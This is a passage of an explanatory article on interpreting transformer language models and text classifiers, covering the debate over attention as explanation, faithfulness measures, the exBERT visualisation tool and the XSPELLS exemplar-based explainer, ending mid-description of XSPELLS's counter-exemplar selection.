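# Explaining transformer language models and attention-based text classifiers: exBERT, XSPELLS and the limits of attention as explanation

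## Attention, text classifiers and what counts as an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam, or positive or negative for a film review. A language model is a program that predicts words from the words around them, and with some further training the same network can usually work as a classifier. Both compute their outputs from millions or billions of numbers learned in training, so reading the code reveals almost nothing about why one particular review came out as negative. Since the middle of the 2010s many researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have looked for the answer in attention, a mechanism in these networks that gives each word a numerical weight, and have read the weights as a record of which words mattered. That reading is in dispute: Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not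 Explanation*, tested it and rejected it, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, challenged their tests, and Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) have since written an introduction to the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*

Small classifiers are still useful alongside large chat models, typically for spam filtering, safety checks and routing support tickets. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a specialised model can decide in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a chat model typically takes between half a second and five seconds to generate an answer and can cost 40 to 400 times as much.

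### From words to a label

Given the three-word review "dull slow film", the classifier first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's BERT model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. In the smaller of BERT's two main versions, each vector has 768 numbers.

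A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called its hidden state, using information from the other tokens. Near the top of the stack, the hidden state at "film" therefore represents more than the word itself, and may well include the information that the film was dull. This matters a great deal when people treat the importance of a position as the importance of the word there.

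To label a text, the classifier needs one vector that represents the whole text. BERT uses the final hidden state of a special classification token, which the software places in front of every input. The model multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to get one score per label, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 1.5 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

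### The attention formula

Attention is the step that mixes information between tokens. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made standard, the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are these vectors stacked into tables. To update one token, the network computes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It then divides each dot product by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

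Suppose that d is 4 and that the dot products for "dull", "slow" and "film" are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output would be (0.76, 0.33).

Dividing by √d makes the weights less peaked. Vaswani and colleagues used keys with 64 entries, so they divided by 8. Without that step, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have been 16, 8 and 0, and "dull" would have received 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme scores make softmax's gradients too small for training to work well.

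### Two designs that share a name

Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of the early debate concerned a rather simple network. A BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the text one word at a time, once in each direction, carrying a running memory and producing one hidden state h per word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a score, often with the "additive" formula vᵀ tanh(W₁h + W₂q) instead of the dot product, where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. The query q may come from a second text, such as a question about the first. When there is only one text to classify, q is a learned constant or is omitted. Softmax converts the scores to weights, the network adds up the weighted hidden states, and a final layer turns that sum into a prediction. Each word has exactly one attention weight, and all information from the text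 reaches the prediction through that one weighted sum.

The transformer, designed by Vaswani and colleagues, uses attention instead of a recurrent network. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices, and joins their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's input to its output, so a token's vector also reaches the next layer without passing through attention. BERT's base version has 12 layers of 12 heads (144 in total), and its large version has 24 layers of 16 heads (384 in total).

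Transformers also differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In BERT, every token can attend to all the others, before and after it. In GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model's task is to predict what comes next. The software enforces this by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. When such a model updates "slow" in the example, it cannot attend to "film", and the scores of 2 and 1 for the remaining words give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

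For a text of 20 tokens, the BiLSTM classifier produces 20 attention weights, while BERT-base produces a 20-by-20 grid for each of its 144 heads, or 57,600 weights. BERT's architecture doesn't determine which of these to show a user, so someone has to choose. A common choice is to take the last layer's attention weights from the classification token to the other tokens and average them over the heads. *Learning to Explain* (2026) argues that averaging, or using only one direction, can throw away useful information. Its method keeps all 12 heads and both directions, which gives 24 numbers per token, and trains a separate network to convert them into an importance score. The need for a second network suggests that the weights are not an explanation on their own. A result about attention in a BiLSTM may or may not apply to BERT, and the word "attention" alone doesn't make clear which design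 a claim is about.

### Why a heatmap looks like an explanation

A heatmap shades each word of a text according to its attention weight. Jain and Wallace show one for a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The classifier's output is 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and "waste" stands out in the heatmap. A reader would naturally conclude that "waste" made the model call the review negative, because the heatmap gives each word a share of the total weight, and the weights come from inside the model rather than from a separate program that estimates how it works.

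Scholars have often endorsed the inference too. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls attention weights a direct indication of what is most important to the model, but urges great care in drawing conclusions from them. Outside text, *An Asynchronous Federated Learning Platform for Lung Adenocarcinoma Grading via Foundation Models* (2026) presents attention heatmaps of tumour slides as the model's "basis" for its grading.

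*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) states the assumption behind using attention as an explanation, which is that the attention weight at a word's position accurately measures how important that word was for the decision. This assumption combines two claims. The first is that the hidden state at a position represents the word at that position. Bastings and Filippova object to this claim because the vectors that attention weighs may already contain information from other words. The second is that a larger weight on a hidden state means a larger influence on the output. This claim needs an experiment, since the output also depends on what the value vectors contain and on everything the network does after the weighted sum.

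### Kinds of explanation

A heatmap is a token-level explanation of why a text got its label, and it gives each input token a score. An example-based explanation instead shows similar sentences with the labels the classifier gives them, and a concept-level explanation describes the text in terms a person would use, such as "complains about the service".

*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) reports explanations from two methods for the review "i love this story", which a classifier of Amazon reviews scored 0.8. LIME highlights words in the review, so readers see directly which ones got credit. XSPELLS returns new sentences, such as "i love something", which gets the same label as the review, and "just terrible music and", which gets the opposite label. It also lists the words that recur among them, with "love" at the top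 for the sentences with the same label. Readers have to work out what the sentences have in common, but they get some idea of where the classifier's decision boundary lies.

Token scores become hard to use as texts get longer. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, argue that a highlighted region of an image makes sense at a glance, while a score for each word of a long document can overwhelm the reader. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts from a patient's notes whether a hospital stay will be longer than the median. Across 20 discharge summaries, the words that LIME picked out were often function words of little interpretive value. Explanations based on concepts are easier to understand, but somebody must decide which concepts to consider. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc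 Interpretability for Neural NLP*, also warn that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less.

Methods also differ in the access they need. Black-box methods submit texts to the classifier and use only its outputs. LIME, for example, queries the classifier on many altered versions of one input and fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near that input. The surrogate's coefficients serve as word scores. Other methods use the model's gradients, hidden states or attention weights. A black-box method can explain any classifier, even one available only as an online service, but it cannot show what an individual attention head does. Calderon and Reichart analysed about 2,000 papers, using a language model to sort them, and found that researchers outside the field rarely use explanations of internal components and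 prefer popular tools such as LIME.

Finally, an explanation can be local, about one prediction, or global, about the model's behaviour over all the texts it may be given. In Calderon and Reichart's example, a physician wants to know about the patient at hand, while a scientist wants the general pattern. An attention heatmap is local, so a few of them can't establish a global claim such as "the model relies on adjectives", which would require a systematic count over many texts.

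### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. To show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, they imagine a system that attaches a heatmap to every prediction. The heatmap highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content-word heatmaps more convincing, so they trust the correct predictions more and make better decisions, even though none of the heatmaps has anything to do with how the model works.

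The example is contrived, but it shows that users can do better even with explanations that are random by design. Better user performance is therefore not evidence that explanations are faithful, though it is often used as such. Asking people whether the highlighted words look right does not help either, because they could tell whether the explanation was faithful only if they already knew how the model reasoned, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge seeing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it.

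Testing faithfulness is difficult because nobody has a correct account of the model's reasoning to compare with. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers rely on proxies instead, and that their conclusions can vary with the proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the usual tests to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
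- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Erasing the parts with high scores should then change the output.

All three assumptions are open to doubt. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, so the first assumption seems unreliable as a general principle. Much of the disagreement over attention depends on which of these assumptions an experiment uses.

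Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, though they leave open how to measure this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one formal version, in which an explanation is faithful only relative to a named model, a named family of interventions and a tolerance for error. The interventions must also be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Many common tests fail this last condition, including the simplest, deleting a word.

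### Measuring importance and change

Deleting a word gives its leave-one-out importance: the change in the model's output when one token is missing from the input. With several labels the output is a list of probabilities, so one needs a single number for the distance between two lists. Jain and Wallace use the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the classifier gives "dull slow film" probabilities of 0.88 for negative and 0.12 for positive, and gives "slow film" 0.60 and 0.40. The leave-one-out importance of "dull" is then

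TVD = ½ (|0.88 − 0.60| + |0.12 − 0.40|) = 0.28

The TVD always lies between 0 and 1, and with two labels it equals the size of the change in either probability. Measuring a word's importance by deleting it has known weaknesses. "Slow film" is still passable English, but many deletions leave a broken sentence, and the output may then change because the input is strange rather than because an important word is missing. Redundancy can also make important words appear unimportant. If "dull" and "slow" would each be enough for a negative label, deleting either one changes little.

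Gradient importance avoids deletion. It is the rate at which the output changes as a token's input representation varies slightly, and for a neural network one backward pass through the model yields it for all tokens at once, where leave-one-out needs a separate run for every token. For a one-line case, let x be a single number that represents "dull", and let the probability of a negative label be p = 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). The gradient is

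dp/dx = 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.99

The word's gradient nearly vanishes once the model is confident, even though the word's role in the formula stays the same. Bastings and Filippova discuss this problem, known as saturation, and add that a gradient measures sensitivity to a change in the word rather than the word's contribution to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input representation is one common way to estimate that contribution.

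To compare two sets of attention weights, Jain and Wallace use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(a‖b), which is the sum of aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) over all positions i. The JSD averages the divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint m. If a is the earlier set of weights (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and b is the same set reversed, m is (0.38, 0.24, 0.38), and

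JSD = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m) ≈ ½ (0.25) + ½ (0.25) = 0.25

The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when no word gets weight from both, for instance when one puts all its weight on "dull" and the other on "film". If two heatmaps differed that much while their predictions had a TVD near 0, they would highlight entirely different words for nearly the same output.

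## exBERT: inspecting attention and token representations

BERT computes too many attention weights to read one by one, even for a short sentence. exBERT, an interactive tool from IBM Research and Harvard, lets users browse these weights and search a collection of sentences for words that the model represents similarly. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) present it as a tool for forming hypotheses about a model, which researchers then have to test by other means. exBERT builds on a statistical study of BERT's attention heads and on an earlier viewer that draws attention as lines between words.

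### What BERT's heads attend to

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether individual heads in BERT-base follow grammar. For each word, they treated the other word that received the most weight from a head as that head's prediction. They compared these predictions with the labelled dependency relations, or grammatical links between pairs of words, in Wall Street Journal sentences. In "the dog chased a cat", for example, "cat" is the direct object of "chased" and "a" is the determiner of "cat". Grammatical partners often stand a fixed distance apart, so the baseline always picked the word at a set distance, such as the next word, using the best distance for each relation.

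| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Auxiliary | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 |
| Object of a preposition | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Here 8-10 means head 10 in layer 8. The results for determiners and direct objects are striking because BERT learned from unlabelled text. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beats the fixed-distance rule, and no single head does well at grammar overall. The information is spread across heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads, together with standard word vectors, it found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words, compared with only 30% when the attention came from a BERT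 with random layer weights. Head 5-4 also links mentions of the same person or thing rather well, picking a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple rule-based system and 27% for always choosing the nearest mention.

A head's attention can also match grammatical relations simply because of word order. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connected grammatically related words. The highest share, 42%, belonged to a head that attends to the previous word almost regardless of what it is. Adjacent words are often grammatically related, so this head scores well without responding to grammar. The fixed-distance rule in Clark and colleagues' study guards against mistaking such a head for one that tracks grammar.

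Clark and colleagues also distinguish their question of what BERT has learned from Jain and Wallace's question of whether attention explains predictions. An attention head may reliably track direct objects even if a film-review classifier built on BERT does not use it.

### Drawing attention as lines

The best-known attention viewer is BertViz, presented in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) and developed from a 2017 design by Llion Jones. Its head view prints the sentence in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and colours distinguish the heads. A second view shows a thumbnail of every head in the model, so users can look for unusual patterns and enlarge them.

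BertViz can also display the entries of the query and key vectors behind an attention pattern. Vig noticed that attention in one GPT-2 head decreased steadily with the distance between tokens. The query vectors were nearly the same for every token except the first, so the pattern seemed largely independent of the text's content. A handful of vector entries accounted for most of the pattern.

These views show where a head attends and, to some extent, how it computes that attention. They don't show what information the hidden states at those positions contain, and Hoover and colleagues built exBERT largely to reveal this information.

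### The Attention View

exBERT's Attention View also draws curves between two copies of the sentence. The user types a sentence, chooses a layer and selects any combination of heads, whose attention the tool then adds together. Hovering over a token isolates the curves into and out of it and brings up the words that the model considers most likely at that position. With BERT and similar models, clicking can also mask a token, which replaces it with a blank that the model has to fill in from the context.

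Another switch hides special tokens, such as BERT's classification token, which often attract a lot of attention but seem to contribute little. exBERT then rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. If the special tokens hold 0.90 of the weight and three words hold 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, exBERT displays the three words' weights as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This makes faint patterns visible, but a thick curve can then stand for very little attention. The effect can be large, since Vig and Belinkov found that in GPT-2 an average of 57% of attention went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads.

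### The Corpus View

The Corpus View is the main difference between exBERT and BertViz. It needs a reference corpus, which can be as small as one novel. To prepare it, the user first runs spaCy, a language-processing program, to label every word with its part of speech, its dependency relation and whether it belongs to a name. The model then processes the same sentences, and exBERT stores the hidden state of every token at every layer.

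When the user selects a token in a new sentence, exBERT compares the token's hidden state with every stored hidden state from the same layer. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. exBERT lists the 50 most similar tokens, each in its original sentence. Histograms show the parts of speech and dependency relations of these matches and of the tokens they attend to most. If 45 of the 50 matches are verbs, a natural hypothesis is that the hidden state encodes "this is a verb", even if the selected token is a blank. For GPT-2, which predicts the next word, the histograms instead describe the word after each match.

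The same search works for attention heads. At each position a head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which has 64 entries in BERT-base. Hoover and colleagues scale the output of each head i in layer l to length 1, writing the result as h̃, and join the results end to end to get what they call the context embedding:

C⁽ˡ⁾ = Concat(h̃⁽ˡ'¹⁾, …, h̃⁽ˡ'ⁿ⁾)

With 12 heads, that makes 768 numbers. To search by some heads only, exBERT sets the entries of all the others to zero in the query vector. The stored vectors stay complete. Because every head's part has length 1, a query with k of the n heads has length √k and a stored vector has length √n, so the similarity works out as

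cos(query, stored) = (sum of the cosine similarities for the k selected heads) / √(kn)

The denominator is the same for every stored token, so only the selected heads affect the ranking. With one of 12 heads selected, a perfect match scores only 1/√12, or about 0.29, but still ranks first. With two heads selected, a token whose similarities are 0.9 and 0.1 ties with one whose similarities are both 0.5.

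This search compares the heads' outputs, whereas a line drawing shows only which tokens they attended to. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019), the first description of the tool, discusses an early BERT head that always attends to the next word and so looks purely positional in a viewer. A search on this head's output for "of", in a sentence that contains "of her city", returned 50 tokens at which the head also attended to the next word. But the matches were typically prepositions too, and the words after them were often possessives such as "his" or "her". The head's output therefore carried information about the following word as well as its position. A drawback of the scaling is that it discards the size of each head's output, so a head that adds almost nothing to the layer counts as much in the search as one that adds a lot.

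### The masked word "escape"

The main worked example in the 2020 paper uses BERT-base and a sentence about a girl who ran to a pub "to escape the din of her city". Hoover and colleagues masked "escape" and used *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* as the reference corpus to find the layer at which the model identifies the missing word as a verb.

At layer 1, the blank attends mostly to itself, and its hidden state is most similar to those of punctuation marks and determiners, which are very common in English. Hoover and colleagues conclude that it holds no meaningful linguistic information yet. At layer 6 the search still doesn't connect the blank with verbs, but by layer 9 it clearly does. Searches by context embedding, using all of a layer's heads together, show a verb pattern considerably earlier than searches by hidden state.

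The architecture may explain this gap. The context embedding contains only what the heads have just gathered from the sentence. The hidden state also includes the token's previous vector, carried over by the residual connection. For a blank, that vector holds little information at first, so the verb information may take several layers to dominate. Hoover and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

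They also looked at individual heads:

- In head 5-3, the blank attends to the "to" just before it, which spaCy labels an auxiliary. The closest matches for this head's output are verbs, and most of them attend to an auxiliary as well.
- Head 7-5 connects prepositions with their objects. A search for "in" across part of Wikipedia returned many sentences with the same pattern.
- In head 5-5, "she" and "her" attend strongly to the name "Kim" and hardly to anything else. The corpus has no labels for which words refer to the same person, so exBERT couldn't check this directly. The matches do suggest that the head connects pronouns with names rather than with words such as "woman" or "mother".

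Hoover and colleagues describe these results as replicating Clark and colleagues, but none of the three heads matches the one that Clark and colleagues found best for the same relation, which was 4-10 for auxiliaries, 9-6 for objects of prepositions and 5-4 for mentions of the same person. Several heads may track the same relation, and a difference in numbering could explain the mismatch for mentions of the same person. Still, exBERT reproduced the kind of finding but not the ranking of heads, since a few example sentences could hardly establish a ranking.

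In the 2019 version of the example, the heads that attended most to a word were not the best guide to how the layer represented its grammatical role. In a search with all the heads of one layer, 18 of the 50 matches attended most to a direct object, just as the blank attended to "din". No single head showed this pattern. Hoover and colleagues then searched with the six heads that attended most to "din", but this mostly returned objects of prepositions. A different pair of heads came closer, though it also picked up determiners.

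### The nurse and the doctor

For GPT-2, Hoover and colleagues used the sentence "The man visited the nurse and told him to attend to his patients." They selected "told" and looked at which words the model predicted next. GPT-2 cannot attend to later words, so its predictions depend only on "The man visited the nurse and told". They then replaced "nurse" with "doctor".

| Occupation in the sentence | Probability of "her" | Probability of "him" |
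|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90% | 6% |
| doctor | 18% | 68% |

The probability of "her" falls by 72 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two predictions is at least 0.72 out of a maximum of 1. Yet the attention patterns in the last three layers look much the same for both sentences, so someone who saw only those curves would have no reason to expect the predicted pronoun to change.

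This can happen because the attention formula multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds the results. Suppose that a head at "told" gives a weight of 0.6 to the occupation and 0.4 to "man", and that the value vectors are (1, 0) for "nurse", (0, 1) for "doctor" and (0.5, 0.5) for "man". The output is (0.8, 0.2) in the first sentence and (0.2, 0.8) in the second, although the weights are identical. The curves show the weights but not the contents of the value vectors.

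Hoover and colleagues compared the attention patterns by eye and didn't report a measure such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They also mention only the last three layers, so attention may have differed earlier in the network. Still, their example shows that attention in the last layers can look similar even when the predictions are very different. Jain and Wallace's best-known experiment concerns the reverse case, in which very different attention goes with nearly the same prediction.

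An earlier example from Vig, also with a doctor and a nurse, seems to show the opposite. Vig had GPT-2 continue the text "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He". The continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" was the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor", so the bias was visible in the attention weights.

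The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Vig's sentence contains two people, and the model has to connect the pronoun to one of them, which depends on where it attends. In Hoover and colleagues' sentences, the occupation is always in the same place and only its meaning changes. Attention patterns are therefore more likely to reveal a bias in Vig's sentence than in Hoover and colleagues'. In both cases, the evidence that GPT-2 is biased comes from its output after one word is changed, and a black-box test could have provided the same evidence. Neither example is enough to estimate how often the bias occurs, which would take many sentences and occupations.

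### What a search cannot establish

Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that exBERT gives statistics for only a few neighbours of one token at a time, and that these neighbours don't necessarily show how a head or a hidden state behaves in general. They recommend using the tool to narrow down hypotheses quickly, then testing those hypotheses statistically on a larger scale. They also warn that relying on attention alone as a faithful explanation can lead to faulty interpretations, and cite the 2019 papers on both sides of that dispute.

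The histograms also need careful interpretation. Twenty nouns among 50 matches might be a strong result or roughly what chance would give, depending on how common nouns are in the corpus, so a proper test would compare the matches with a random sample of tokens. A search can only return sentences from the chosen corpus, and a children's novel from 1900 has few sentences like those in a discharge summary. The histogram labels come from an automatic parser, which makes mistakes. exBERT works with models that predict words, so it displays likely words rather than a classifier's labels. It can help a researcher understand the language model underlying a classifier, but it doesn't directly explain why a review was classified as negative.

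### exBERT today and the tools that followed

exBERT no longer seems to be under active development. The code repository, *exBERT* by Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, gives the version as 0.9 and refers to a 2020 version of the Hugging Face software for running transformers. It supports corpus searches only in English, and the stored vectors can take up many gigabytes. According to SourcePulse's *exbert* page, from early 2026, the last change to the code was two years old. A simpler online version on Hugging Face, which shows attention but has no corpus search, was still running in late 2025.

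SourcePulse lists about 8,000 GitHub stars for BertViz, compared with about 600 for exBERT, and shows that BertViz was updated within the previous month. Its documentation, *BertViz*, now includes a warning that attention weights do not necessarily explain predictions directly, and refers users who want to explain predictions to other tools. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use attention weights for debugging and analysis.

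Other viewers mainly explain how the architecture works. Transformer Explainer, for example, shows GPT-2's next-word prediction step by step, although *AnimatedLLM* (2026) considers it too technical for lay users. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *MoEXViz* (2026) points out that the older viewers, including BertViz, don't show this routing.

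The closest current counterpart to exBERT is *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic. It starts from a large set of texts rather than one sentence and shows where a head is most active. It also breaks an attention score down into features, which are patterns in the hidden states, such as "mentions Zambia", that a separately trained network has learned to pick out. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code it published, but Neuronpedia, an open platform for studying the internals of models, has adopted the tool. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

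One of Luger and colleagues' cases follows the procedure that Hoover and colleagues recommended. While browsing a head in the model Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to the item that doesn't belong in a group. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were all in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But on ordinary text, many of the head's most active examples didn't clearly fit the description.

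One of those examples shows again why the word at a position can mislead. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended strongly to an unrelated "a". The feature analysis showed that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the hidden state at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A heatmap would have shown the attention to "a", but explaining it took the features and the replacement test.

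Some of these tools now also let researchers change a model's internal state. Anthropic released software in May 2025 that graphs how features influence one another and the output, and lets users change a feature's value to test whether the output changes as the graph predicts. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that such interventions are essential because attention visualisation can suggest plausible hypotheses, but only intervention can establish which components drive the model's computations.

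## XSPELLS: explaining a classifier with generated example sentences

XSPELLS explains a classifier's label for a text by generating similar sentences and showing how the classifier labels them. Unlike exBERT, it does not use attention or any other part of the model's inner workings. *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars* (Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri, 2020) introduced the method for tweets and film reviews. *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2022) extended it to spam comments, political claims and questions.

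For each text, XSPELLS returns five generated sentences with the same label (exemplars) and five with a different label (counter-exemplars), along with the five most frequent words in each group. In one example from Lampridis and colleagues, a neural network labelled the YouTube comment "check out this video on youtube" as spam. The exemplars included "check out my black dubstep video" and "yeah check out this playlist on youtube", and one counter-exemplar was "eminem beat eminem in the cross fire". A reader could reasonably conclude that the network reacts to invitations to look at something.

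### LIME, Anchor and broken sentences

Lampridis and colleagues designed XSPELLS to fix a fault in two earlier black-box methods, LIME and Anchor. LIME fits its surrogate, a linear model m, to versions of the text with random words deleted. For each shortened version x′, m predicts the classifier's output b(x′) from the words that remain, and LIME chooses the m that minimises

Σ exp(−d(x, x′)² / σ²) · (b(x′) − m(x′))²

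where d is the distance between the original text x and the shortened version, and σ sets how quickly the weight of a version falls with distance. Versions close to the original therefore count most. For the YouTube comment and a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, LIME gave "check" a score of 0.39 and "out" 0.31. No other word scored more than 0.04.

Anchor returns a rule instead of scores. It looks for a few words that, when kept, nearly always lead the classifier to give the same answer even if the other words are replaced with similar words of the same part of speech. For the same comment and random forest, the rule was that a text containing "out" and "youtube" is spam. This rule held for every variant that Anchor generated.

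LIME's deletions often leave broken sentences, as leave-one-out importance does. Anchor also produced broken variants of the comment, including "file out play list on youtube" and "get out loud online on youtube". The explanation may therefore describe how the classifier behaves on texts that never occur in practice. Deleting words also produces few variants when the text is short, as a five-word text has only 30 shortened versions. Because LIME scores only words already in the text, it cannot identify a new word that would have changed the label.

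### Variational autoencoders

XSPELLS gets its sentences from a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder compresses a text into a short vector, and the decoder is trained to turn the vector back into the text. The space of possible vectors is called the latent space. If nearby points decode to similar sentences, a program can find neighbours of a sentence by decoding points near the sentence's vector, which is much easier than editing words.

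An ordinary autoencoder learns only to reproduce its training texts, so a point between two of their vectors may decode to nonsense. The variational version reduces this problem by adding noise. For each entry of the vector, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder has to work from a random draw from that normal distribution. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

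where the sum runs over the entries of the vector. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the standard normal distribution. It is 0 for an entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 0.82 for one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. It pulls the distributions of different texts towards the same region, so that they overlap and leave few gaps.

The two terms conflict. If the encoder gave every text μ = 0 and σ = 1, the second term would vanish, but the vector would contain no information about the text, so the decoder could not reliably reconstruct it. The weight β sets the balance between a space without gaps and accurate reconstruction.

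### From one sentence to ten

Lampridis and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the text "the stupid brown fox", which a classifier has labelled as hate.

1. The encoder converts the text into a vector z, with 500 entries in the autoencoders that Lampridis and colleagues built.
2. XSPELLS draws 600 random points in the latent space and keeps the 200 closest to z.
3. The decoder turns these points into sentences, such as "stupid red dog", and the black box labels them.
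4. If fewer than 40% of the points have the rarer label, a standard procedure called SMOTE adds more of them. It places each new point somewhere on the line between two neighbouring points with that label. If 150 of the 200 sentences were hateful, for example, the other 50 would make up only 25%, and SMOTE would add to them.
5. A decision tree learns to predict the black box's labels from the latent vectors. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the seventh entry is above 0.3, and ends in a "leaf" that gives the label. The tree is the surrogate, with the same role as LIME's linear model.
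6. XSPELLS follows z down the tree to its leaf. From the other points in that leaf with the label "hate", it takes the five closest to z as exemplars. In the illustration these include "stupid brown fox" and "stupid red dog".
7. The counter-exemplars come from outside that leaf, and the black box must have given them a different label. Here they include "lovely brown cat" and "cute red cat".
8. XSPELLS counts the words in each group. The frequent ones are "stupid", "silly" and "fox" for the exemplars, and "lovely", "cute" and "cat" for the counter-exemplars.

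Users never see the tree, because its rules use latent entries that mean nothing to a person. Lampridis and colleagues leave translating these rules into words to future work. The tree's main effect on the explanation is to narrow the choice of exemplars. If the leaf of z contains only hateful sentences, every sentence with another label is already outside it, so the leaf rules out none of them in step 7.

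The labels come from the black box, not the surrogate, so each exemplar shows the classifier's actual output for a particular sentence. Anyone with access to the classifier can check that output with one query. A LIME score, by contrast, is an estimate that may be wrong. Whether ten exemplars make a good explanation depends on which sentences XSPELLS selects.

### Choosing varied counter-exemplars

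The five closest counter-exemplars may be near copies of one another. In 2022 Lampridis and colleagues therefore replaced the choice by distance with one that rewards variety. From all the candidates, XSPELLS looks for a set S of at most five that maximises

h(S) = (number of candidates covered by S) − λ · (sum of the distances from z to the members of S)

Each member of S covers itself and its four nearest neighbours among the candidates, and a candidate covered by two members counts only once. The weight λ is 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance from z to the closest candidate. The distance penalty is therefore always ½ for the closest candidate and 1 for a candidate twice as far from z.

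Trying every set would take too long, since 100 candidates already allow about 75 million sets of five. XSPELLS instead adds one candidate at a time. At each step it picks the one with the largest value of

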